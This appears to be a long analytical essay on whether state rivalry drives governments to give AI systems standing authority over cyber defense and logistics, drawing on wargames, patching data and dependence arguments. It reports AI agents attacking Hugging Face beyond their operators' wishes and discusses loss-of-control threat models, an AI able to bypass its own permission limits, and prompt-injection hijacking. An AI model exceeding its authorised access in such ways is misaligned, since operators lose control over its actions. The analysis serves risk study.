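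A policy that varies an AI system's authority with the threat avoids giving it wide authority for years when nobody is attacking. But unless the Army rehearses the wartime settings realistically, the system will first use its widest authority during the worst attack, when an error would do the most harm and officers would have the least time to notice it.

In the second exercise, on 21 July, the think tank CSIS ran a wargame for members of two House committees. The scenario began with a large Chinese military exercise around Taiwan in the summer of 2027. According to a release from the House Committee on Homeland Security, an AI agent trained on public information about both countries' cyber strategies simulated attacks on American infrastructure, including freight railways, port terminals and utilities. The members had to decide which networks to defend first and whether moving American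 forces would deter China or make the crisis worse.

Representative Michael McCaul, who led the members taking part, called for "a decisive American lead in the AI race" and for using AI to defend the systems Americans rely on. Defense One (2026) quotes him as saying that China was three to five months behind, but in the committee's release he said that it was "no longer months behind us". Either estimate supports his conclusion, which suggests that the pressure doesn't depend on the exact size of the gap.

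CSIS's *Red Kraken*, an article about the exercise, shows how one state's interpretation of another's intentions can worsen a security dilemma. It interprets a July speech in which Xi Jinping cast Beijing as the leader of a new global AI order as a declaration that China intends to dominate the United States in AI. That may be right, but a state can want to lead an international order without wanting to dominate a particular country.

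The same article pairs the speech with the attack that OpenAI agents carried out, without orders, on Hugging Face, an online AI community. It cites both events as reasons to look at how to strengthen American cyber defenses. That is sensible, but an incident in which AI agents exceeded what their operators wanted can strengthen both the case for caution about AI agents and the demand for AI defenses.

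There is less evidence about Chinese thinking. Scharre reports that some Chinese scholars have written about a battlefield "singularity", a point at which combat moves too fast for human decisions. American scholars call a similar idea "hyperwar". These are hypotheses rather than orders to automate, but they could influence policy if planners in each country read the other's scholars and conclude that the rival expects to remove people from decisions.

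Some people in government also favor caution. In the US, CISA has advised beginning with low-risk uses of AI agents, while the Army is considering wartime autonomy. The Defense Department's 2018 AI strategy, which Scharre quotes, called for systems that are "resilient, robust, reliable, and secure". He adds that military institutions have strong reasons to want robust equipment, and often accept extra weight or worse usability to get it. For the premise to hold, rivalry must therefore overcome this resistance.

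### RAND's cyber surprise

RAND has studied how American officials might behave if China suddenly gained a large advantage in cyber AI. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a newsletter article about RAND's report, says RAND ran six sessions in 2025 with its analysts, outside experts and, in some cases, former senior national security officials. The participants played the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president in emergencies.

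The Cyber Surprise scenario begins when American intelligence learns that China has an AI system named LING MAO, which can write software, analyze it and fix flaws in it. American spies start losing their longstanding access to Chinese networks as the flaws disappear. Over the next week, cyberattacks hit American manufacturing, banking and telecommunications. Others cripple systems in Taiwan just before a typhoon. The evidence points towards China, but the attacks might also come from an AI beyond its operators' control, or from someone else exploiting the confusion.

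Many players wanted to escalate. They argued for sabotaging the Chinese system, or for using the United States' remaining access to Chinese networks before it disappeared. Others raised the possibility of stealing the model. Several described the choice as "use-it-or-lose-it" because they feared a lasting shift in power and thought this threat could justify risking retaliation. The players had no reliable intelligence about how capable LING MAO was, or even how far comparable American models had come.

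The scenario opens with a classic security dilemma. LING MAO's first visible effect is to make Chinese networks safer, which any government might want for its own. This alarms the Americans because their ability to spy on China, and perhaps to retaliate against it, depended on flaws in those networks.

However, the exercises support only part of the premise. Players accepted high risks under time pressure, but the risks they favored were attacks on a rival, and the account doesn't describe them handing American defenses to an AI. It also doesn't describe any comparison sessions in which a criminal gang, rather than China, launched the same attacks, so it is hard to tell how much of the haste came from rivalry and how much from the emergency. People may also take more risks with imaginary countries than with their own.

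Players repeatedly said that governments would need playbooks, prepared in advance, for protecting infrastructure, managing economic disruption and coordinating with allies. RAND's *Infinite Potential* later included Cyber Surprise among five scenarios in a study of loss of control. The study drew on 26 games held between June 2025 and February 2026, and it also collected the capabilities and playbooks that players thought necessary. A playbook could reduce the pressure to improvise during an attack, including by giving an AI new authority, but it could also grant that authority in advance.

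### How much risk a government would accept

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that officials could come to accept a risk of at least 10% of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. They contrast this with the risk tolerance of Arthur Compton, a physicist who helped lead the Manhattan Project to build the atomic bomb. Some scientists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and Compton would accept at most a three-in-a-million chance of that.

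Someone could arrive at a much higher tolerance than Compton's by weighing the risk of losing control against the risk of domination by a rival. For example, an official might believe that racing ahead with AI would cut the chance of domination from 40% to 20%. If the official considers the two outcomes equally bad, racing looks worthwhile as long as it adds less than 20 percentage points to the risk of losing control. If losing control would be ten times as bad, the limit falls to 2 percentage points. To set the limit at three in a million, the official would have to consider losing control nearly 70,000 times as bad. These numbers are also illustrative, but they suggest that people who disagree about racing might differ in how bad they consider each outcome. Someone who thinks humanity would survive domination but not a loss of control should accept a far smaller risk of losing control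 than someone who considers the two equally bad.

The claim is a prediction about how officials might reason, and Compton's example partly counts against it. He was also in a race, because the United States wanted the bomb before anyone else had it, but he still had a very strict limit on risk, so rivalry evidently doesn't force people to accept large risks. It may have helped that physicists could calculate whether the atmosphere would burn. Nobody can calculate the chance of losing control of an AI system to within a few parts in a million, so a government that adopted Compton's threshold could hardly deploy any powerful system. Once a strict limit looks impractical, officials have to choose a looser one, and rivalry is likely to affect where they set it.

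The pressure is strong enough that even Hendrycks and colleagues, who warn about losing control, consider AI-enabled weapons and the careful integration of AI into military command increasingly essential to a country's strength. Their double-digit figure applies to a race for the most advanced AI, in which officials may believe that national survival is at stake. A government automating its power grid has less to gain and would probably accept less risk. The second premise can be true at much lower levels of risk, because it requires only that governments delegate without good evidence of reliability.

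### Pressure in smaller wars

Most research on AI and war deals with the great powers. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, study civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts that don't pit great powers directly against each other. For two dangers, escalation into a great-power war and catastrophic terrorism, they find little support for the assumption that these conflicts matter much less as a source of catastrophe than conflict between great powers. They consider their case for a third danger, loss of control, too speculative to quantify.

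Kempkey and colleagues first argue that a government at war, short of time and resources, may deploy a capable AI system without spending long on safety. But commanders have little reason to choose an untested system unless testing would delay deployment much or make the system perform worse. They may also prefer predictable systems, since one that mistakes its own side's radar for an enemy's is of little use. Kempkey and colleagues therefore call this route plausible but highly conditional.

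War may also give AI systems more access and authority. After years of fighting, a fragile state may have too few trained people left and may use AI in their place for intelligence, coordination and decisions. A misaligned system would then have more information and power to pursue its own objectives. This effect could be much smaller, or even reversed, if the AI assists the remaining staff and people can still check its reports and step in.

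The most speculative part of the argument concerns detection. Leaders who expect AI to bring a decisive advantage may deploy it early and make choices that are hard to undo. Several different AI systems may then interact with one another and with people, which makes failures harder to predict, trace and stop. When a power station goes down in a war zone, for example, engineers may be unable to tell whether the enemy attacked it or their own AI isolated it by mistake. But AI and intelligence from public sources, such as satellite images, could also help people monitor what is happening.

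All three routes require the people fighting these wars to get highly capable AI, perhaps by downloading a publicly released model. Even then, Kempkey and colleagues conclude only that more such wars could increase the danger. They don't show that this has happened, and we can infer little about the Pentagon from a shortage of trained staff in a failing state.

Smaller wars may still affect the great powers indirectly. Kempkey and colleagues think it likely that such conflicts speed up military competition in AI, because they show what new systems can do in battle and help those systems spread. This judgment is about the direction of the effect, not its size. If they are right, a war between two minor powers could lead a major power to automate its defenses even though no one has attacked them.

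### Competition without an arms race

Scharre agrees that military competition in AI is dangerous but denies that it is an arms race. He relies on a 1979 definition by Michael Wallace, which requires abnormally fast growth in military spending by two or more countries, caused by their competition rather than by domestic forces. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5% a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race above 10%, sometimes as high as 20 or 25%. The United States and China are rivals of roughly comparable strength whose defense policies depend on each other, so they arguably meet his other conditions, but they do not meet the one on spending growth. Scharre cites an estimate that the US Defense Department spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7% of its budget.

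He also argues that AI is more like electricity than a weapon such as a missile. Armies use electricity for many purposes, and it also strengthens the civilian economy. The most important long-run advantages may come from higher productivity rather than from anything the military buys.

The spending figure is now old, and it measures AI's share of one year's budget rather than how fast spending is growing. But even a newer figure wouldn't settle whether rivalry pushes states to delegate defense to AI, because delegation can cost very little. An army that already owns a defensive AI can give it standing authority by no longer requiring an officer to approve each action. Two countries could do this in the same month without increasing their defense budgets. The second premise can therefore be true even if Scharre is right to object to the term "arms race", and he supports much of it himself.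 He warns that governments that believe they are in a race may cut corners on testing, whether or not the race is real.

His main example of what happens when a military cuts tests is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Four crashes during its development killed 30 American service members, but the program continued. Under pressure to keep to its schedule, the program had run only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. That condition later caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 people.

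The military's wider accident record makes it harder to rely on commanders' preference for reliable systems. Between 2006 and 2020, more than 5,000 American service members died in accidents unrelated to war, nearly 32% of all deaths in the US forces. Scharre calls such rates business as usual. Military institutions regard some accidents as an unavoidable part of preparing to fight. They may accept accidents involving AI in the same way, although an automated defense could harm more than the crew of one aircraft.

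### Pressure from inside the state

The V-22 also shows that a military can cut corners even when no rival is close to catching up. The program's manager said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than completing the tests. A defense ministry could rush an AI system for the same reason, for instance to avoid losing the money at the end of the budget year.

Staffing is another motive. In *The Cyber Gap*, a September 2026 report from the Council on Foreign Relations, Ferren, Segal and Doshi argue that the United States lacks the defenses to counter Chinese hacking and needs to rebuild its federal capacity. Hiring and training people is one way to do that, but software that acts by itself may look quicker and cheaper, particularly for night shifts and small utilities that struggle to recruit specialists. Even without a foreign enemy, a water company might let an AI isolate its pumps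 from the internet because it can't afford an engineer to watch them overnight.

Domestic politics can also slow automation down. RAND's *Infinite Potential* games on the economic effects of AI, typically two-hour sessions with ten to 16 players, revealed no easy way to reconcile competition with stability at home. Adopting AI faster to keep up with China could worsen unrest over lost jobs, while going slower could mean losing economic and geopolitical ground. A government worried about unemployment may therefore hesitate to replace its own staff, but it is likely to be less hesitant to automate posts it has never managed to fill.

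These domestic motives reinforce rivalry. A minister who wants to save money will find it easier to get approval by mentioning China, so official statements about the threat are imperfect evidence of why a government delegates. In the game, a domestic saving of 0.3 would raise the payoff from delegating, and a state would then delegate alone whenever x was below 0.8 instead of 0.5. At x = 0.7, two states that fully trusted each other to restrain would still both delegate, because a rival's promise would not solve domestic problems such as a water company's lack of an engineer for the night shift.

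## Cyber defense: which decisions are handed over

States that give in to this pressure still have to decide what to hand over. The first half of the argument's third premise is that effective delegation requires wide access and authority, but whether it does depends on the task. Cyber defense includes at least six tasks, and an AI can do some of them on a copy of the software, without connecting to a live power grid. The table gives rough values for a power company.

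| Task | Access needed | Time available | Can people undo it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finding flaws in software | A copy of the software | Days to months | There is nothing to undo, unless the finding leaks |
| Writing and testing a patch | A copy and a test machine | Hours to weeks | Yes, by rejecting the patch |
| Installing the patch | Administrator rights on live machines | Hours to weeks | Often, but not the outage it caused |
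| Detecting an intrusion | Permission to read activity across the whole network | Seconds to minutes | An alarm changes nothing by itself |
| Isolating machines or revoking credentials | Power to cut links and close accounts | Minutes | Yes, but not always the consequences |
| Acting outside one's own network | Entry into computers that others own | Minutes to months | Often not |

An AI needs standing authority only when a person would take longer to approve an action than the attacker needs to succeed.

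### Finding flaws and writing patches

To look for flaws in a program, an AI needs the code and a machine to run it on. A false report wastes a few hours of someone's time. To write a patch (a change to the code that removes the flaw), the AI also needs tests that show whether the program still works.

The final of the AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025 tested both tasks. DARPA, the US military's research agency, and its health counterpart planted 63 flaws in real open-source programs and gave seven teams' systems about 143 hours to find and patch them without human help. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems together found 54 of the flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), taking an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch and spending about $152 per task. It also reports that they found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted,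 though *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) later put that number at 25.

Those totals combine seven systems, and many of the flaws were fairly easy to find. Zhang and colleagues found 34 of the 63 with a standard technique called fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of varied inputs until one makes it crash. The systems that finished second and third also stopped working partway through the competition. If an AI guarding a live network stops, the network loses its protection at once, whereas a company can restart a flaw-finder the next morning.

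The patches were less reliable than the contest's automatic checks suggested. Zhang and colleagues asked two simpler AI agents, both using a model from February 2025, to patch the same flaws. People then reviewed every patch that passed the checks and rejected 20 of 53 from one agent (38%) and 26 of 57 from the other (46%). Some patches stopped the crash without removing its cause, such as by limiting an endless loop to a fixed number of rounds. Newer models may do better, but an AI that installed its own patches whenever they passed the tests would put some faulty patches into live systems.

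In April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave about 50 organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a much stronger model that had not been released to the public, to find flaws in widely used software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by late May. Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects itself. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 findings that the model had classified as serious and confirmed 91% as real flaws and 62% as serious ones.

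Patching lagged far behind reporting. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in open-source software to the maintainers and knew of 97 patches, according to company figures quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 and knew of 629 patches (Anthropic, 2026). The patched share doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch tripled, from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

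Critics doubt that all the findings deserve attention. The security expert Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, objects that Anthropic withheld the details outsiders would need to check its claims. Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, compared severity ratings in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). Of the findings that both the AI and the maintainers had rated, the AI rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers only 51.3%. In November he counted only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger and compared them with 37,966 findings, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports. That comparison is too harsh, because the larger number covers what Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) calls candidates, meaning every crash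 or suspected flaw before anyone has checked it. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, has a stronger complaint. He analyzed 34 reports from Glasswing and concluded that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities.

OpenAI's Daybreak program, which began in May 2026, puts more emphasis on repair. Its software tests suspected flaws in an isolated environment and proposes fixes (The Hacker News, 2026). By late June it had scanned more than 30,000 codebases, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026). Human reviewers had marked over 70,000 findings as fixed, and automatic checks had marked more than 500,000. OpenAI gives no error rate for the automatic checks, so the larger number is hard to interpret.

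Almost all of this work was finding and repairing flaws, and the AI had little authority over live systems. The systems in the AI Cyber Challenge ran on isolated networks. Daybreak's users choose which changes to apply. According to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), the security companies that offer its models to customers review the findings before anyone acts on them. A few uses come closer to live defense. At one bank taking part in Glasswing, the model helped detect and stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, uses OpenAI's models to propose patches and plan temporary blocks, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network*. Neither example shows an AI acting without approval.

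The third premise is therefore false for finding flaws and drafting patches. A government can delegate most of that work to an AI that has no access to live systems, and it can take the work back at any time.

### Why patches take so long to install

Once a patch is published, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw, then exploit it on systems that haven't installed the patch. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports that Google found at least one operation that no longer needed a human to turn a new patch into a working attack.

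Most organizations take weeks to fix flaws that attackers are known to be using. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* quotes CISA officials, who cite figures from the telecoms company Verizon. Organizations fully fixed only 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time for a full fix rose to 43 days.

The number of patches is part of the problem. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed nearly 1,100 flaws in its November 2026 update, compared with about 100 a month in 2025. Few flaws are urgent, though. Of the roughly 95,000 that researchers cataloged in 2026, only about 200 were on CISA's list of flaws that attackers were using.

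In June 2026 CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws within three days and let them postpone many others. At one agency, about 1% of flaws fell under the three-day deadline and more than 60% could wait for the next system update, according to Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026). Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list of exploited flaws, doubted that more than a hundred agencies could meet the deadline. Private power companies don't have to follow the order.

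Organizations have good reasons to be slow to install updates. Updates can break things. Help Net Security's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026) describes a Microsoft update from April 2026 that failed to install on some servers and could make others restart repeatedly, including the domain controllers that check users' logins. Microsoft had to issue emergency fixes. Staff also have to find every copy of the faulty software. In November 2026 researchers published a flaw in Java, which runs many business programs. A later issue of Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) points out that the fix meant replacing Java everywhere it was installed, including inside packaged applications that an ordinary scan would miss.

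Critical infrastructure is even harder to patch. Jessica Ji and Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) argue in *Why blocking AI models won’t stop the cyber threats they create* (CyberScoop, 2026) that the real challenge is making sure patches work and installing them on systems that are fragile, understaffed and always running. A bank can restart a server on a Sunday night, but a power company may have to wait for planned maintenance to restart the computer that controls a substation.

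An AI with administrator rights could remove much of the delay. Suppose a company has 400 substations, each with one control computer, and a patch that makes one in 50 of those computers fail. If an AI installs the patch everywhere in one night, eight substations will have failed computers by morning. If it patches ten substations a night and checks each group before continuing, it will probably notice the problem within about a week, but a patch that works will take 40 nights to reach every substation. That is nearly as long as Verizon's median, and an AI could shorten it only by testing less or risking more failures at once.

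Defenders can often disable a vulnerable feature until they can update the software. For example, administrators who couldn't update Java immediately could switch off the faulty feature with a single setting and reverse the change later. An AI that could change only a few such settings would have much less authority than one that could replace any software on any machine.

Machines that can change every other machine are also valuable targets. In November 2026, attackers were exploiting a flaw in Puppet Enterprise, which lets staff configure a whole fleet of computers from one server. An AI that installed patches across a power grid would need similar access, and anyone who took control of the AI would gain that access too.

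Installation therefore fits the premise only partly. An AI that installs patches quickly needs wide access, but people can usually approve each patch, because even a three-day deadline leaves them time to discuss it. They could no longer do so if attackers routinely turned new patches into attacks within an hour. Patching also can't replace the defense of a live network. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* (2026), CISA warns that a patch generally doesn't remove an attacker who is already inside.

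### Ten minutes to stop an intruder

To detect an intrusion, an AI has to compare activity across the network. A login at 3 a.m. may look normal until the same account appears on a machine it has never used. The AI therefore needs to read many records, including some that would be useful to a spy, but it doesn't need permission to change anything. To isolate an intrusion, the AI must also be able to cut links or close accounts.

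In this invented timeline, an intruder uses a password stolen from an equipment vendor to enter the power company's network. The intruder takes 10 minutes to reach the server that sends commands to substations. Human approval takes 20 minutes, because the night supervisor has to read the alarm, call the vendor and get permission from a manager.

| Minute | If a person must approve | If the AI isolates automatically |
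| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | The intruder logs in | The intruder logs in |
| 2 | The AI raises an alarm | The AI raises an alarm, closes the vendor's account and cuts off the machine it was using |
| 10 | The intruder reaches the server | The intruder is still locked out |
| 22 | The company cuts the intruder off, after 12 minutes on the server | The supervisor confirms the attack and keeps the account closed |

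Automatic isolation saves the server. Faster detection alone wouldn't, because even with an alarm at minute 0, the intruder would still have ten minutes. The company could instead cut the approval time to five minutes by letting the supervisor decide alone, but that would fail against an intruder who needed only four.

Now suppose the alarm is false, and the AI ends the session while the vendor's engineer is halfway through repairing a transformer's cooling system. Staff can reopen the account in a minute, but in the meantime the transformer may overheat and shut down. Disconnecting the server itself would do more damage. Customers would still have power, but the control room could no longer monitor or operate its substations, so if a storm brought down a line, staff might learn of it from customers' phone calls.

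The less it costs to cut off access, the weaker the evidence needed to justify it. Suppose an intruder on the server would do $50 million of damage, and disconnecting the server would always stop the intruder but cost $500,000. Disconnecting it is worthwhile if more than one alarm in 100 is real. If closing one vendor's account would also stop the intruder and cost only $5,000, it is worthwhile if more than one alarm in 10,000 is real. The company can therefore automate inexpensive cuts on weak evidence and leave expensive ones to people.

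This weakens the premise but doesn't refute it. Isolating one machine requires little authority, but an intruder could start from any of thousands, so the AI needs permission to isolate almost any of them. If an attack appeared on 500 machines at once, an AI allowed to isolate only one at a time could still stop the company's work by isolating them all. And if the intruder has already reached the server, isolating other machines won't help.

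The National Academies based their 2026 consultation on expert judgment and research rather than tests, and made no formal recommendations. The defensive tasks they expect AI to speed up least, such as installing patches, are mostly done on live systems. This helps explain why Glasswing and Daybreak produced findings faster than people could deal with them. It also means a government that wants a faster defense will be drawn towards automating those tasks next.

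It would be hard to show that such a system was ready. The National Academies say that there is no widely accepted way to evaluate AI's cyber capabilities, and that generative AI has no clear guarantees about how it will behave. They also warn that errors and enemy manipulation can spread through automated work. In the timeline, for example, a single false alarm would close an account without a person checking it first.

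### When approval becomes a reflex

A company might let the AI recommend isolation and leave the decision to its staff, but that works only if they have time to decide. Suppose two reviewers receive 600 recommendations between them in an eight-hour shift, and a proper check takes ten minutes. They can check 96 properly and have to approve, reject or ignore the other 504 without a proper check.

If 99% of the recommendations are correct, a reviewer who approves all of them will be right 594 times out of 600. The habit will seem sensible, and colleagues may praise the reviewer's speed. Carefully checking 96 recommendations at random would catch about one of the six errors. Reviewers also risk more by rejecting a recommendation than by approving it, since letting in a real attacker could end a career, while cutting off an innocent engineer usually requires only an apology. In practice the AI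 then has standing authority, even though the company's rules still require human approval.

Checking every recommendation properly would take 13 reviewers. Fewer would be needed if there were fewer decisions to review, for instance if alerts about the same account were grouped or only large cuts required approval. A more accurate AI may not help, because reviewers have less reason to check its recommendations the more often it is right.

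Patching provides some evidence of what happens when reviewers can't keep up. In October 2026, Anthropic had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 suspected flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Most of the rest were waiting for review, though the company sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for all reports. Canonical, the company behind the Ubuntu operating system, went further and let paying customers choose whether to risk installing AI-written patches before its engineers had finished reviewing them, Help Net Security reports.

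None of this measures how often people approve alerts without reading them. But reviewers of urgent alerts have a stronger reason to do so than patch reviewers do, because an intruder may be ten minutes from the server, while a suspected flaw can wait for weeks.

### Acting outside one's own network

Some defenders may also want to act on computers they don't own. For example, if an attack comes from a server abroad, a government could break into that server and shut it down. Of all the tasks, this one requires the most authority, and its effects are the hardest to reverse. The server might belong to a hospital whose computers the attacker had hijacked. Even if the government restored the server an hour later, the hospital would still have lost an hour of service, and the foreign government would still know about the intrusion.

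Effective defense rarely requires an AI to act against a server abroad without approval. A power company under attack can block the server's traffic at the edge of its own network, which protects it just as quickly and harms nobody abroad. A government has more reason to act abroad when one server is directing attacks on hundreds of companies, but it can usually ask all of them to block the server while officials decide. Operations to learn about an enemy's tools take days or weeks to prepare, so a minister has time to approve them.

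A state could still give an AI this authority because it wanted to punish attackers or feared losing the chance to stop them. Such a system would be much more likely to escalate a conflict than one that isolates the state's own machines, and the need for speed would be a poor justification for it.

### Flaws in the defender

Once a defense depends on AI, attackers can target the AI itself. In a 2021 study for CSET, written before language models became common in security work, Wyatt Hoffman argued that machine-learning systems have flaws that let attackers deceive them. He said defenders can't simply patch these flaws, because the flaws result from how the system learned to tell harmless from hostile activity. For instance, a detector might learn that attackers usually work at night, and so miss one who logs in at noon.

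Hoffman drew two conclusions about conflict between states. The first is that attackers have a reason to break into a target's networks long before any attack, perhaps while developers are still building the defensive system, so that they can study it or sabotage its training. To deceive the system reliably, they need to know its particular flaws, which are hard to discover from outside if it isn't public.

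The second concerns defenders. If a system can't resist every kind of deception, and training it against one kind can expose it to another, its operators need to know what the enemy is planning. The best way to find out may be to break into the enemy's networks. But a state that discovers an intruder can't easily tell whether the intruder is preparing an attack or studying how to resist one. Hoffman feared that this security dilemma could speed up the path to war in a crisis, though he acknowledged that the forecast was speculative.

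Later evidence supports the technical half of Hoffman's argument fairly well. Researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology retrained AI agents on a larger collection of prompt injections, which are hostile instructions hidden in material that an AI reads. Help Net Security reports that the retrained agents were easier to hijack than before in three of four tests. The result fits Hoffman's warning that attempts to harden an AI can make it weaker, though four tests are few and he had a different kind of system in mind.

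He also expected attackers to tamper with the supply of AI software and to provoke false alarms so defenders would stop trusting their systems. In November 2026 someone hid a credential-stealing program in two releases of Microsoft's official software for building AI agents. This was an ordinary software attack, not sabotage of a model's training, but it could give an intruder a way into systems that run on AI. If an AI isolates machines on its own, false alarms could also cause the lockouts Withers warned of, for instance by making the power company's own vendor look hostile.

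The evidence is weaker for Hoffman's claims about states. A group with suspected links to China exploited a flaw in VMware's server software for more than two months before a fix appeared, which shows that some attackers enter networks early and quietly. But states did that before there were AI defenses to study, and the case doesn't show that this group was interested in studying them. Testing Hoffman's claim would require a case in which a state broke into a network to learn how to fool a rival's AI. Governments would probably keep such an intrusion secret if they discovered it, so the lack of a public case is only weak evidence against him.

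His first conclusion relied on the assumption that an attacker would have trouble studying a defense that wasn't public. That assumption is weaker now because many security companies build products on the same few commercial models, and an attacker can practice on a public version of such a model or buy the product. The attacker therefore has less need to break in early, although each customer's settings and instructions may still be secret. A flaw in a shared model is also more valuable to attackers, since the same trick might work against every company that uses it.

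### The same skill on both sides

Finding flaws for defense requires much of the skill needed for attack. To prove that a flaw is real, an AI usually has to produce an input that triggers it, and the AI Cyber Challenge gave points for doing so. A defender uses this input to write and test a patch, while an attacker develops it into an exploit, a working method of breaking into the program or taking control of it.

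The most capable models can also exploit software flaws. In Glasswing, Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library used by billions of devices, and built an exploit that would let an attacker forge the certificates browsers use to recognize a bank's website. Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep attacks. The updated version of GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offers to approved defenders, turned known flaws into working exploits in 39.5% of the tasks on one benchmark, compared with 26% for the general-purpose GPT-5.5.

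AI companies deal with this mainly by controlling who may use the models. OpenAI, for example, controls access more tightly for penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission) than for broad defensive work. Such controls can keep a model away from criminals, but they don't make it less capable of attack when an approved defender uses it.

An AI that looks for software flaws on an isolated network may be able to write excellent exploits, but it can't use them to attack the power grid. An AI that closes suspicious accounts has access to live machines, but it doesn't need to know how to write exploits. A power company could therefore use different models for the two jobs and keep the list of unpatched flaws away from the one with live access.

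A government may prefer a single AI system that finds a flaw, notices an attacker using it and isolates the machine, because that would respond faster and cost less to run than separate systems. Vendors already use the same family of models for several of these tasks. But such a system would have both access to the live network and the skill to bypass the limits on its own permissions.

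## Logistics and infrastructure: dependence and the cost of switching off

A power company that stops trusting the AI guarding its network can disconnect it and keep supplying electricity, though the company would be more exposed to intruders. If the AI also scheduled the power plants, ordered the spare parts and sent out the repair crews, the company could disconnect it only if someone else could do all that work. The second half of the third premise, that delegation becomes hard to withdraw, is most likely to be true in logistics and infrastructure.

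### What AI does now

On power grids, AI mostly predicts and advises. Operators must balance supply and demand minute by minute, and CSIS's *AI for the Grid* describes how AI improves their forecasts by learning how demand depends on weather, holidays, economic activity and habits, sometimes for a single neighborhood or building. Operators who lost these forecasts could probably return to older methods and keep more power plants in reserve, which would cost money but needn't cause a blackout. The grid projects at US national laboratories also leave decisions to the operators.

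AI has a similar role in military maintenance. For years, the US Air Force has used software to predict which aircraft parts are about to fail, and mechanics can ignore predictions that look wrong. Some container ports have had driverless vehicles and automatic stacking cranes since the 1990s, but these perform a narrow set of movements inside a fenced area.

Most larger roles for AI are still only planned. RAND's *The Promise and Peril of AI in the Power Grid* (2024) predicted that AI would play a significant part in managing future grids because people alone couldn't analyze the data fast enough. Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic incentives to bring AI into work that is now too complex or costly for it, including some defense work. Most of today's systems are therefore weak evidence that delegation is hard to reverse. The argument that it is hard to reverse depends on what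 happens to an organization after several years of relying on AI.

### How an army comes to need its AI

Suppose an army supply depot fills 2,000 orders a day, and each of its 40 clerks can process 50. The army installs an AI system that decides what to send, when, and on which truck. These figures are invented.

| | When the AI starts | Five years later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Orders a day | 2,000 | 6,000 |
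| Clerks | 40 | 10 |
| Orders each clerk can process in a day | 50 | 30 |
| Share of orders the clerks could fill without the AI | 100% | 5% |
| Supplies that army units keep in stock | 30 days | 5 days |

Because the AI fills orders within hours, units order small amounts often, and the number of orders triples. Most of the clerks leave because they have little to do, and those who stay see only unusual cases and get slower at routine work. Units keep less in stock because they trust the deliveries. Trucking firms and repair shops connect their own software to the AI's schedule and close their telephone order desks.

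After five years, an army that switched off the AI could fill only one supply order in twenty, and its units would start running out of supplies within a week. A rival that knew this would have a good reason to attack that week. Yet nobody gave the AI any new permissions after the first day. Each change saved time or money, and the officers who approved it were probably right.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a similar process across whole economies and armies, one that doesn't require any AI to seize power. AI first handles emails and administrative tasks, then takes over departments and supply chains, until people need more AI just to keep up with the pace it has set. They call this self-reinforcing dependence. It leads to irreversible entanglement, their term for a state in which people have lost the skills to take over again and removing AI would risk collapse. Finally, governments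 cede authority to automated defenses because a force without them would be outmatched.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives reasons to expect dependence on AI to grow faster than it can be reversed. A company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, but a human expert takes years to train. Organizations also stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace. For example, the depot might stop training clerks two years before the AI arrived. The AI would then be hard to remove from the day it started, and if it arrived late, the army would be short of clerks in the meantime.

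This mechanism doesn't justify calling the dependence "irreversible", since in peacetime the army could spend a year retraining clerks and rebuilding its stocks. Hendrycks and colleagues also compare AI to power grids, which no country can shut off without immense harm. But operators can still direct a grid they can't shut down, so dependence alone isn't loss of control. Dependence becomes dangerous when people can no longer correct a system and have to remove it instead.

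Stix and colleagues define a "state of vulnerability" as one in which AI systems have, or could acquire, enough access, permissions and capability to cause a loss of control if something triggered it. They think society will probably reach this state eventually unless it is strategic about handling the pressures to deploy AI. An army in the depot's position would struggle to leave that state quickly, even if it recognized the danger.

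### When switching off is worth the cost

Let q be the chance that a system is acting harmfully, H the harm that switching it off would prevent, and S the cost of switching it off. Its operators should switch it off only if

qH > S

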